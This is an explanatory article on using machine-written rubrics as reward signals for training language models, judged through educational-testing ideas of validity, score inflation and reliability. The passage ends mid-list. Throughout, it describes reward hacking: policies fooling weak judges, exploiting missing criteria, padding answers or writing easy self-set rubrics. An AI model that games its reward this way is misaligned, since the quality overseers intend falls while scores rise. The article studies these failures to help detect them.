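# The reliability and validity of machine-written rubrics as reward signals

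## What a rubric reward is and how language models write rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a piece of work, such as a student's essay. Since about 2025, AI developers have also used rubrics to train language models. One model writes an answer, another scores the answer against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. That score is the rubric reward. Experts can write good rubrics, but slowly, and a training run may need tens of thousands of them. So developers usually have a language model write the rubrics too, which means that models both set the criteria and do the grading.

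Such a score should ideally be reliable and valid, two terms from educational testing. Reliability is the degree to which scores stay the same when something that should not matter changes, such as which model does the grading. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score in a given way and using it for a given purpose. Training also risks reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward while the quality that the reward is meant to represent stays the same or falls.

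### Why rubrics became rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and learns to produce more answers like those that scored higher. This works well in mathematics and programming because a program can compute the score by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. These checks cannot determine whether advice to a patient is sound, an explanation of a chemical reaction is complete, or a story is good.

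Developers could already train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to pick up on length and formatting, and that they need a great many comparisons. Developers could also ask a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 10, but this leaves the basis for the rating unspecified. Gunjal and colleagues proposed splitting the judgment into separate criteria that are each easy to check. A mathematics problem with a known answer is then a special case in which the rubric has only one criterion and a program grades it.

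Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, had a model criticise and compare answers using the same general principles for every prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat it as the pioneer of rubric-guided reinforcement learning. In 2024 researchers began to have models turn a single instruction into a checklist of yes/no questions, and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used such checklists as a training signal for 130,000 instructions. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, date the broad use of rubrics as rewards to 2025 and 2026. The practice was still current in November 2026, when *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* described two rounds of it.

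### From prompt to reward

A language model, the generator, writes a rubric for each prompt, such as a medical question, and gives each criterion a weight. It usually does this once, before training begins. The model being trained, called the policy, then writes several answers to the prompt (16 in the runs of Gunjal and colleagues, eight in *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*). Another language model, the judge (many papers call it the verifier), decides which criteria each answer meets. A formula turns those verdicts into one number per answer, the reward, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the policy.

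Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, state the formula in its usual form:

$$r(y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,v_k(y)}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k(y)$ is 1 if the judge finds that answer $y$ meets it and 0 if not. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer that meets it loses points. The denominator includes only positive weights, so the reward is at most 1, but it can fall below 0 for a bad answer.

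An invented example shows the arithmetic. A user writes: "My father is 70 and takes warfarin. He hit his head an hour ago but feels fine. Can we wait and see?" Answer A says to take him to an emergency department now, because warfarin makes bleeding inside the skull more likely. Answer B also explains the bleeding risk, lists warning signs and advises against aspirin and ibuprofen. But it says that someone who feels fine has no serious injury, and that the father needs emergency care only if a warning sign appears.

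| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to go to an emergency department now, even though he feels fine | +10 | met | not met |
| Explains that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding in the skull | +5 | met | met |
| Lists warning signs such as vomiting or confusion | +3 | not met | met |
| Advises against aspirin and ibuprofen | +2 | not met | met |
| Says that feeling fine rules out a serious injury | −8 | not met | met |

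The positive weights add up to 20. Answer A earns 15 points, for a reward of 15/20, or 0.75. Answer B earns 10 points and loses 8, for a reward of 2/20, or 0.10.

Papers vary the formula. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for every fault an answer avoids and divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The same verdicts then yield 23/28 (0.82) and 10/28 (0.36), so the gap between the two answers shrinks from 0.65 to 0.46. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using no formula. The judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. Developers then don't have to choose weights, but nobody can inspect how the judge weighs the criteria.

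### What training does with the number

A common choice for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) recounts, served to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. An earlier method, PPO, needs a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

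$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, called the advantage, is positive for answers above the group's average and negative for those below it. Training makes the answers above the average more likely. Suppose the policy had written two more answers about the father, with rewards of 0.75 and 0.40. The four rewards would have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.27, so Answer A would get an advantage of +0.92 and Answer B −1.47.

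Only reward differences within the group matter. If a judge adds the same amount to every answer's reward, the mean rises by that amount and the advantages don't change. An error that favours one answer does change them, and dividing by the standard deviation can magnify it. Suppose four equally good answers all deserve 0.50, but the judge wrongly credits one of them with a criterion worth 0.05. That answer's advantage is 1.73, which is larger in magnitude than either answer's advantage in the earlier example and comes entirely from the judge's error.

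If every answer in the group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, as *RePO* (2025) describes. This is why developers put so much emphasis on writing rubric criteria that some answers meet and others fail.

### How a language model comes to write a rubric

The simplest way to generate a rubric is to show the model only the prompt. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that the conditions for success should be fixed before any answer is scored, and adds small programs to check hard constraints. Such rubrics are usually criticised as bland, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *RubricHub* that they drift towards generic or invented criteria with little connection to what models actually write.

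*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares two ways of generating checklists. In the first, a model writes the checklist directly from the instruction. In the second, the model first sees answers of varying quality and lists the ways they could fail. When people graded the checklists for 50 instructions, the second method scored higher on testing one thing per item (90 against 68) and on covering what mattered (82 against 74). GPT-4o graded the checklists for all 500 instructions and also preferred the second method overall, but it scored the first higher on coverage. Because the samples differ, this is only weak evidence that a model may misjudge whether a rubric is complete.

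Another approach, used in *Rubrics as Rewards*, is to show the generator a reference answer. Its instructions call for 7 to 20 items, each with a short title, a one-sentence description and a label. Essential items are facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid. Important items cover key reasoning and completeness, Optional items cover style and extra depth, and Pitfall items name common mistakes. To train with the formula, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the labels with weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, for about 20,000 prompts each. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items.

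One published rubric shows what a reference answer contributes. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends a cautious 150, so the rubric has an Essential item for recommending about 150 mEq. This item is far more specific than anything in a generic rubric, but it also ties the reward to one author's figure. A well-argued answer with a different dose would fail it, and any error in the reference would carry over into the rubric.

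When a developer has pairs of answers with a label for the better one, the generator can infer criteria from the label. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show the generator both answers and ask for criteria that explain the preference. Some of these are hard rules, which are explicit demands in the prompt such as a word limit, and others are principles, such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and they keep the rubric only if the judgment matches the label. Finally, they train a smaller generator on the kept rubrics to write new ones from the prompt alone.

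Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, use a similar loop in their method, also known as Auto-Rubric. The model revises a rubric until the rubric picks out the preferred answer or the attempts run out. They then pool the criteria and keep a subset whose meanings differ as much as possible. From 70 pairs they obtained about 60 criteria and grouped them under five headings.

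The filter in both methods is weaker than it looks because the generator has already seen which answer won. A rubric can pass by naming any feature that separates the two answers, even if that feature didn't make the winner better. The labels also don't always come from people. Liu and colleagues used existing reward models to choose the best and worst answers for their medical and scientific data, so the criteria there reflect what those models score highly.

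Other developers focus on refining drafts. Li and colleagues built rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in three stages. First, a generator drafts criteria using an example answer. Next, a model merges drafts from several different generators to reduce the effect of any single generator's blind spots. Finally, a model uses two high-scoring answers to add harder criteria. For example, a check on whether code is correct might become a check on whether it handles an edge case efficiently. Medical and writing prompts end up with more than 30 criteria each.

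Tkachenko and colleagues draft five rubrics per prompt and test them on answers from a stronger and a weaker model. They keep the draft whose criteria best separate the two, fill its gaps, and delete criteria that the weaker model meets noticeably more often. This assumes that the stronger model's answers are better. They usually are, but a criterion can also pass the test by rewarding a habit of stronger models that is unrelated to the task, such as writing longer answers.

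Finally, the policy can write its own rubric. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), it writes the criteria before the answer, and in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model proposes the criteria for its own reasoning. A policy rewarded for meeting its own criteria can raise its reward by writing easy ones.

### One prompt or many

Most of these methods produce a rubric for a single prompt, but the five headings of Xie and colleagues can be used unchanged to grade answers to any prompt. *Health-SCORE* (2026) likewise applies a fixed list of health criteria, including whether an answer contains unsafe advice. Shan and Shao place general principles and prompt-specific rubrics at opposite ends of a scale of how far the prompt determines the criteria.

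Reusable rubrics are easier to check than prompt-specific ones, because an expert can read a single rubric, argue over its wording and try it on many answers. But general criteria miss what a particular question requires, and Gunjal and colleagues give this as the reason for the poor results of a four-item generic rubric in their training runs. Prompt-specific rubrics can include criteria for the right drug or dose, but each one is new and probably nobody has read it. The medical set in *Rubrics as Rewards* alone contains about 155,000 criteria.

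### HealthBench, the physician-written comparison

The main human-written counterpart is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models on health questions. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries. The work took 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a conversation's score is calculated with the formula above. Most criteria belong to one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria are used in many.

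HealthBench has limits as a benchmark. Most of its conversations are synthetic and short, as Liu and Liu note, and real patients wander off the subject more. Physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model normally applies them, so a HealthBench score depends on a machine judge. Researchers can check that judge against 60,896 physician verdicts, as *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) did. But those verdicts cover only the consensus criteria, which made up just 15% of the criteria in that study's own grading of 3,474 answers, so they don't measure how well a judge applies the other 85%.

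### Where error enters

Errors can enter a rubric reward through the generator, the judge or the method of turning verdicts into a number. The two answers about the father on warfarin show all three kinds of error.

If the generator had left out the emergency department and the penalty, the rubric would consist of the three remaining items, worth 10 points. Answer A would score 0.5 and the dangerous Answer B would score 1.0, and even a careful judge could not correct this. With the full rubric, the judge could still make a mistake. Answer B mentions emergency care, but only if symptoms appear. A judge that skims might accept this for the first criterion, which would raise B's score from 0.10 to 0.60. Even with a sound rubric and correct verdicts, the weights can still distort the result. If every criterion counted for one point and the fault subtracted one point, both answers would score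 0.5.

Signs and cut-offs are also part of the combining step, and they are easy to get wrong. Gunjal and colleagues say they word Pitfall items positively, as things a good answer avoids, and so give them a positive weight in training. But the Pitfall item in their published acidosis rubric begins "Does not mention the risks" of rapid overcorrection and has a weight of −1. If that item had the training weight of +0.9 and a judge read it literally, an answer would score higher for leaving the risks out.

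Papers differ on when HealthBench sets negative scores to zero. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) does so for each conversation, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) averages over conversations first and sets only a negative average to zero. The choice changes the benchmark's total score. In training, setting every negative reward to zero would give a poor answer with a negative score the same reward as a dangerous one.

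To separate these sources, Mahmoud and colleagues grade the same answers with the same rubrics twice, once with the judge used in training and once with a reference panel of three stronger judges from different companies. Any difference between the two sets of grades must come from the judging. They then compare grading with the rubric to grading without one, which exposes faults in the rubric. Because the weights stay the same in the first comparison, a bad weight can show up only in the second, where it looks like a fault in the criteria.

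Definitions of reward hacking also overlook criteria missing from the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking as a widening gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. This detects a policy that has learned to fool a weak judge, but not one that exploits a missing criterion, because both judges score it highly and the gap doesn't widen.

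## What educational testing asks of a valid rubric

Educational testing has a detailed account of how a missing criterion affects a score. The field's main reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly and last revised in 2014. The definition of validity given earlier follows the *Standards*. It implies that evidence must support a particular interpretation and use of a rubric's scores, and that no rubric is valid apart from these.

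Suppose a teacher ranks 40 essays with a rubric that counts paragraphs, sources and linking words. Students who write well tend to use more of all three, so the ranking may come close to a careful reader's. If the teacher hands out the same rubric in advance next term, students can raise their scores by citing sources they haven't read and adding needless linking words. The rubric is then a poor target for students, even if it ranked the first 40 essays well.

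The choice of rubric also depends on whether the scores will be used to judge individuals or describe groups. According to the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020), analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately, are often more accurate for judging individual students. Holistic rubrics, which give one overall score, are thought to be easier and cheaper for describing populations. Benchmarks and rewards differ in a similar way. A benchmark averages over thousands of answers, so errors in opposite directions cancel. In training, each answer's reward counts. Random errors still cancel to some extent over many updates, but an error that always favours the same kind of answer builds up.

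### Five kinds of evidence and two threats

The *Standards* sort validity evidence into five kinds. Evidence based on content concerns whether the criteria cover what they should. A doctor who read the rubric for the father on warfarin would object if no criterion mentioned the emergency department. Evidence based on response processes concerns what graders and test-takers actually do. If a judge gives credit for the warning signs because the answer looks thorough, its verdict is weak evidence that the answer includes them.

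Internal structure is how the criteria relate to one another. If the scores on all 30 criteria of a medical rubric rise and fall with the length of the answer, the rubric measures the same thing 30 times and the weights hardly matter. Relations to other variables are how the scores compare with something outside the rubric, such as which answers physicians prefer. Finally, consequences are the effects of using the scores, including unintended ones.

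Specialists have long argued over whether a test's social consequences bear on its validity. The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose 1989 chapter *Validity* shaped the current view, counted them as part of validity. Critics replied that the harm done by misusing an accurate score is an ethical matter and does not make the measurement less sound. The *Standards* take a middle position, in which a bad consequence counts against validity if it stems from a flaw in the measurement. The dispute matters little in practice for a rubric reward, because developers compute the score only to change the policy.

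Messick also named the two basic ways a measurement can fail. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of the construct, the quality it should measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary with something other than the construct. The warfarin rubric without its emergency item underrepresents medical soundness, and a judge that favours long or confident answers adds irrelevant variance. One form of irrelevant variance, which Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness, occurs when clues in the test let some people score well without the ability being tested. A phrase that reliably earns credit from a judge, whatever the rest of the answer contains, would be such a clue.

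Training does not reward a policy for keeping up a quality that the rubric leaves out, so that quality may decline unnoticed. If an irrelevant feature raises the score, training directly pushes the policy to produce more of it.

### Kane's chain of inferences, applied to a reward

A developer can't judge from a list of evidence types how much evidence is enough. Michael Kane's answer is to write down every inference between the observed performance and the decision, then test each one, an approach he sets out most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). He usually distinguishes scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision inferences. For a rubric reward, these inferences are as follows.

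| Inference | What it assumes | In the case of the father on warfarin | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The reward reflects what the answer contains | The judge notices that Answer B recommends emergency care only if symptoms appear | Experts check the judge's verdicts |
| Generalisation | Another acceptable rubric draft, judge or run would give much the same result | A second draft of the rubric also puts Answer A above Answer B | Repeated generation and repeated judging |
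| Extrapolation | Answers that score well on such rubrics are better answers | Physicians also prefer Answer A | Comparison with an independent measure of quality |
| Decision | Making high-scoring answers more likely produces a better policy | The trained policy gives safer advice to other people on blood thinners | Training runs, assessed with a measure that played no part in the reward |

Each inference needs its own evidence. A generator that writes the same bland rubric every time supports generalisation perfectly but may still fail at extrapolation. In *PReMISE*, a framework for auditing rubrics that apply to many prompts, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) write that "agreement is not validity", since judges can agree on a flawed reading.

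The decision inference is harder to support in training than in most examinations, because training with the rubrics changes the policy whose answers they score next. An admissions test scores an applicant's essay once, and the decision to admit doesn't change the essay. If a developer shows before training that rubric scores match physicians' preferences, that result covers only the answers the policy wrote at that time. After hundreds of updates, the policy may write kinds of answers that no physician compared, so the developer has to test the extrapolation again.

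### What research on human rubrics found

Jonsson and Svingby's *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007), the most cited review of rubric research, covered 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make grading more consistent, especially when the rubric is analytic and specific to the topic, and when graders also get example answers or training. Machine-written rubrics for single prompts are already analytic and topic-specific, and developers can supply examples by showing the judge graded answers. In *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric grading, Rao and Callison-Burch gave a judge five graded examples, and its accuracy on university chemistry answers rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of 819 verdicts, 54 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong.

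Training can matter far more for human graders. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, describe a large study of notes that medical graduates wrote about patients. In the pilot, disagreement between graders accounted for 76% of the variance. After the researchers doubled the graders' training time, that share fell to 12%.

Jonsson and Svingby were much more guarded about validity. They held that rubrics do not by themselves make judgments valid, because a clear rubric can lead graders to agree on the wrong thing. They urged researchers to validate rubrics against a broad framework such as Messick's, which few had done. Most of the 20 studies that Reddy and Andrade reviewed did not describe how instructors had developed their rubrics. Reddy and Andrade found only four papers that discussed validity, and three of those dealt mainly with whether the wording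 and content suited the students. In one case, a university borrowed another university's rubric for the literature reviews in master's theses. The borrowing university's graders consistently gave higher scores than graders from the university that had designed the rubric. Reddy and Andrade attributed the difference to the borrowers using the rubric on beginners, when it was meant for students who were finishing their reviews.

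Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, show how a rubric can fail at the level of response processes. They wrote two essays on economic globalisation. One was elegant but did not answer the question and cited nothing. The other answered every part of the question but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Education students, many of them new teachers, and business students each graded one essay, first without a rubric and then with one. The rubric gave writing mechanics only 10 of its 100 points, so the essay that answered the question should have scored much higher. With the rubric, the education students gave the elegant essay an average of 68 and the other 58.5, while the business students scored the two about equally. The essay with no citations received an average of 8.65 out of 15 on the item for citations.

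The rubric also made grades less consistent. The standard deviation of the grades for the same essay rose from between 10 and 13 points to about 15. The study has several weaknesses. Hardly any of the graders had training in this rubric, everyone used it second, the reported numbers of graders don't add up, and some recorded marks exceed the maximum for their item. These problems make the exact averages hard to trust. But an essay without citations should get no points for them under any reading of the rubric, and Rezaei and Lovorn attribute the points it got to the graders' overall impression of the writing.

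The layout of a rubric can encourage such spillover. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, examined a rubric from a large writing test. They found evidence that aligning the levels of different criteria, a common design, threatens validity because graders may not judge each criterion independently. Rao and Callison-Burch try to prevent this in machine grading by sending the judge each criterion in a separate request, so that one verdict can't influence the next. But the judge still reads the whole answer each time, so polished prose can influence every verdict.

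In education, a rubric normally combines a set of criteria with a description of what work looks like at each level of quality, from poor to excellent. Most machine-written rubrics lack these levels, and most rubrics used as rewards are weighted lists of yes/no questions, which by this definition are checklists. Rao and Callison-Burch are unusual in supporting ordered levels and unordered categories as well as yes/no verdicts.

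Whether a rubric uses a checklist or levels affects what a policy can learn. Under the checklist item "lists warning signs", two vague signs tacked onto the end of a response earn the same credit as a clear account of what to watch for overnight. With levels, a judge could distinguish between them, but the distinction would be finer and probably less consistent. Checklists also tend to reward things that are easy to count. A response can meet the criterion "cites three sources" even if the sources are irrelevant or unreliable, which is why education researchers strongly emphasize choosing criteria that describe the quality of the work.

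### Rules for writing a criterion

Most advice on rubric design comes down to a few rules. Each criterion should cover one behaviour that a grader can observe in the work, and its wording should leave little room for interpretation. Together, the criteria should cover the construct. Roy and colleagues turned the rules for single criteria into five checks, and three language models vote on each check. A criterion passes if it measures a single behaviour, does not contradict itself, can be judged from the material provided, describes high and low scores concretely, and makes clear when it applies.

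A bad criterion for the question about the father would be "Gives complete, concise and empathetic advice that keeps him safe." It bundles several qualities, so there is no right verdict for advice that is complete but cold. Completeness and concision also conflict. The judge can't see whether the father stays safe, because that depends on what happens after the conversation. The criterion doesn't define how much detail counts as "complete", and "safe" could refer to bleeding, another fall or a drug interaction. Answer B, which is long and full of helpful detail, might well pass.

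A better version splits the criterion into separate items, such as "Says to go to an emergency department now, even though he feels fine" and "Acknowledges that the user is worried", which a judge can check against the text. The information available to the judge matters as much as the wording. Roy and colleagues give the example of a customer-service answer that invents a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics. A rubric that asks only for something "helpful, factual, and clear" may lead a judge to score that answer highly. Even a criterion about the return window would help little if the judge hadn't seen the policy. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion, so it doesn't have to guess.

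Coverage is the hardest rule to enforce because it concerns the list as a whole. Each item in the shortened warfarin rubric could pass all five of Roy and colleagues' checks, yet the rubric gave the dangerous answer full marks. Greater precision can also make coverage worse. Rezaei and Lovorn's graders complained that the rubric was too broad, but the researchers wondered whether a more specific one would leave less room for creativity and critical thinking.

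Some critics think the problem has no solution. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* recounts their objections that no list of criteria is ever complete and that some aspects of quality are hard to put into words. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, reply that researchers should investigate such limits empirically. This seems right for rubric rewards too. Leaving a quality off the list matters little if it usually accompanies the listed ones, but becomes a serious problem if a policy can produce those without it.

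### Score inflation

The social scientist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. This became known as Campbell's law. School testing was one of his examples. He thought achievement tests could be informative under normal teaching but lost their value once scores became the goal of teaching.

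Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) tested the idea in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*. They studied an American school district that had replaced one commercial mathematics test with another. Scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then climbed back over the next four years. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test, which teachers no longer prepared them for, and they scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had when it was the official test. Much of the recovery was therefore specific to the new test. Testing researchers use the term score inflation for gains that are larger than the learning they are supposed to represent.

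Scores can be inflated without cheating, because a test samples a small part of a subject and teachers can concentrate on that part. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2001), Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton classify ways of preparing for a test by their likely effect. Teaching for longer, working harder and teaching better produce real gains, while cheating produces only inflation. They place reallocation, which moves effort towards the tested material, and coaching, which exploits incidental features of the test, between these extremes. Reallocation inflates scores if pupils neglect material the test should represent, but is harmless if the neglected material is unimportant.

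A rubric also covers only a sample of the qualities that make an answer good, often with fewer than ten criteria per prompt, and a policy can reallocate by devoting more of each answer to what rubrics tend to list. Ellison, in *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*, cites a similar criticism of classroom rubrics, that they encourage students to comply strategically with the stated criteria. A policy can do this without intending to, because training strengthens whatever raised the reward.

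In testing, researchers check gains on the official test by comparing them with gains on an audit test, which covers the same subject but which nobody prepared for. In training, the audit measure could be expert judgment or anything else kept out of the reward. A smaller gain on the audit measure suggests inflation but doesn't prove it, because the two measures may emphasise different parts of the construct. In ASCD's *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics* (1997), James Popham attributed part of the trouble with classroom rubrics to confusing a skill with the test of that skill. He explained that a performance test is only a basis for inferring how well a student has mastered the skill it represents.

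### Whether standards for people suit AI systems

The framework was built for human test-takers and may not apply to language models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a test is calibrated on a particular population, and its scores may not mean the same thing for another. A language model can be scored on a personality questionnaire designed for English-speaking adults, but its answers may not correlate with one another as people's do, and the trait itself may not exist in the model in any comparable form.

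They express the requirement with a standard model of how the score on a test item relates to a trait:

$$X_i=\alpha_i+\lambda_i\,\xi+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\xi$ is the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item responds to the trait, $\alpha_i$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance, meaning that members of either group with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores. If $\alpha_i$ or $\lambda_i$ differs between humans and models, equal scores don't imply equal levels of the trait.

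Much of this objection does not apply to rubric rewards. Sühr and colleagues object to inferring human-like traits, such as intelligence or extraversion, from tests made for humans. A rubric reward requires no such inference because it scores the answer, and the soundness of advice about warfarin does not depend on who wrote it. They also do not reject the theory of testing. They suggest that the *Standards* could serve as a blueprint for AI evaluation, which in their view still lacks a widely adopted framework for developing and validating benchmarks as measurements.

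The point about populations still applies, though, and training makes it more pressing. A student who can list the warning signs of a brain bleed has usually learned something about brain bleeds, so a few criteria can stand for a wider understanding. A policy trained on those criteria may learn to list the signs without that understanding. In the equation, let $\xi$ be the quality of the answer and $X_i$ the score on one criterion. Training that improves the answers raises $\xi$, while training that teaches the policy to meet the criterion without improving the answer raises $\alpha_i$, and the score goes up either way. If $\alpha_i$ changes, the policy before training and the policy after it are two groups without measurement invariance. Only a separate measure of quality can show which term has changed.

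Sühr and colleagues also point out that AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can intervene directly. A researcher can add irrelevant detail to an answer without changing its medical content, then have the same judge score both versions. If the padded version scores higher, and the difference is larger than the variation between repeated scores of the same version, the padding caused it.

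## Reliability coefficients and what they can say about a rubric reward

Researchers usually summarise the consistency of scores with a reliability coefficient, which is 1 when scores agree perfectly and close to 0 when they agree no better than chance. Five are common in work on rubrics and judges. They measure different things, so a value of 0.5 can be a warning sign for one coefficient and unremarkable for another.

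### Agreement between judges

Suppose two judges check 100 answers against the criterion "lists warning signs". Each judge passes 90 answers, and they give the same verdict on 90. That sounds like good agreement. But two judges who each passed 90% of answers at random would still agree 82% of the time, because both would pass 81% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how far the judges get from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

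$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance.

The low value reflects a real problem. Each judge fails ten answers, but only five of these are the same, so when one judge fails an answer, the other agrees half the time. In training, a criterion affects the advantages only if some answers in the group fail it. The failures therefore matter most, and the 90% agreement rate doesn't show how unreliable they are.

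Kappa also declines when one verdict becomes much more common than the other. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) explains this effect and warns against comparing kappa values between studies. In the scenarios that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* modelled, the effect became evident once the more common category exceeded 60%.

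Training can cause this shift. Suppose two judges each get 5% of verdicts wrong, independently of each other. When half of the policy's answers meet the criterion, their kappa is 0.81. When training raises that share to 95%, kappa falls to 0.45, although the judges are as accurate as before and still agree on 90.5% of answers. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and Geijer and colleagues describe it as less sensitive to this problem. It gives 0.88 for the original two judges, compared with a kappa of 0.44. Both numbers are hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the pass rates.

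Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. If a rubric has ordered levels, a judge who rates an answer "good" instead of "excellent" has made a smaller error than one who rates it "poor". Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more.

Both forms of Cohen's kappa compare only two judges. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of judges, any type of scale, and missing verdicts:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

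Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the two judges above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Geijer and colleagues note that alpha does not distinguish systematic bias from random effects, so a low value could mean that one judge is stricter than the others or that the judges disagree unpredictably.

The intraclass correlation can separate these cases when scores are numerical, as whole rewards are. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For judges, the variance of interest is the variance between answers. The absolute-agreement version counts a difference in leniency as error, and the consistency version ignores it. Suppose one judge gives three answers rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and another gives each answer 0.1 more.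 The consistency version is 1 and the absolute-agreement version is 0.89. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when raters show this kind of bias.

### Agreement between criteria

KR-20, short for Kuder–Richardson formula 20, needs only one judge. It measures whether the criteria in a rubric rank answers consistently, and it is the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes/no items:

$$\text{KR-20}=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}{s^2}\right)$$

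Here $K$ is the number of criteria, $p_k$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $k$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others.

A high KR-20 is desirable in a vocabulary test, where every question is supposed to measure the same ability. But a rubric often combines separate qualities on purpose, and a low KR-20 is not a fault in such a rubric. For example, whether an answer warns against aspirin may have little to do with whether it advises taking the father to hospital, and a good rubric should check both.

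A high alpha does not show that an instrument is reliable or that it measures a single construct, as Zakariya (2022) stresses in *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research*. Alpha also rises with the number of items. With an average correlation of 0.1 between criteria, ten criteria give an alpha of about 0.53 and 30 give 0.77. Near-duplicates raise it further, so *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical rating scales, treats values above 0.90 as suspicious. A generator that words the same demand in six ways could produce a rubric with a very high KR-20.

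| Coefficient | What it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two judges' verdicts in categories | The judges agree far more often than their pass rates alone would produce |
| Weighted kappa | Two judges' ratings on ordered levels | The same, with large disagreements counting more |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of judges on any scale | The judges disagree much less than chance would produce |
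| Intraclass correlation (consistency) | Numerical scores from several judges | The judges see the same differences between answers, even if one judge is more lenient |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | Numerical scores from several judges | The judges give nearly the same scores |
| KR-20 | The criteria, using one judge's verdicts | Answers that meet one criterion tend to meet the others |

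### Splitting the variance by source

A rubric reward can change because the generator wrote a different rubric or because the judge gave a different verdict on a second run. A coefficient for agreement between judges doesn't measure the variation that comes from the rubric draft. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, covers several sources of variation, called facets, at once. Researchers score the same answers under many combinations of conditions and estimate how much of the variance comes from each facet. They can then use those estimates to calculate how reliable other designs would be, such as one with more judges.

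Imagine that a generator writes many rubrics for the question about the father, and that a judge grades the same answers with each rubric several times. The following variances are invented, for rewards between 0 and 1:

- Differences between answers, averaged over all the rubrics, have a variance of 0.010.
- The answer-by-rubric interaction has a variance of 0.006. It is large when different rubrics favour different answers.
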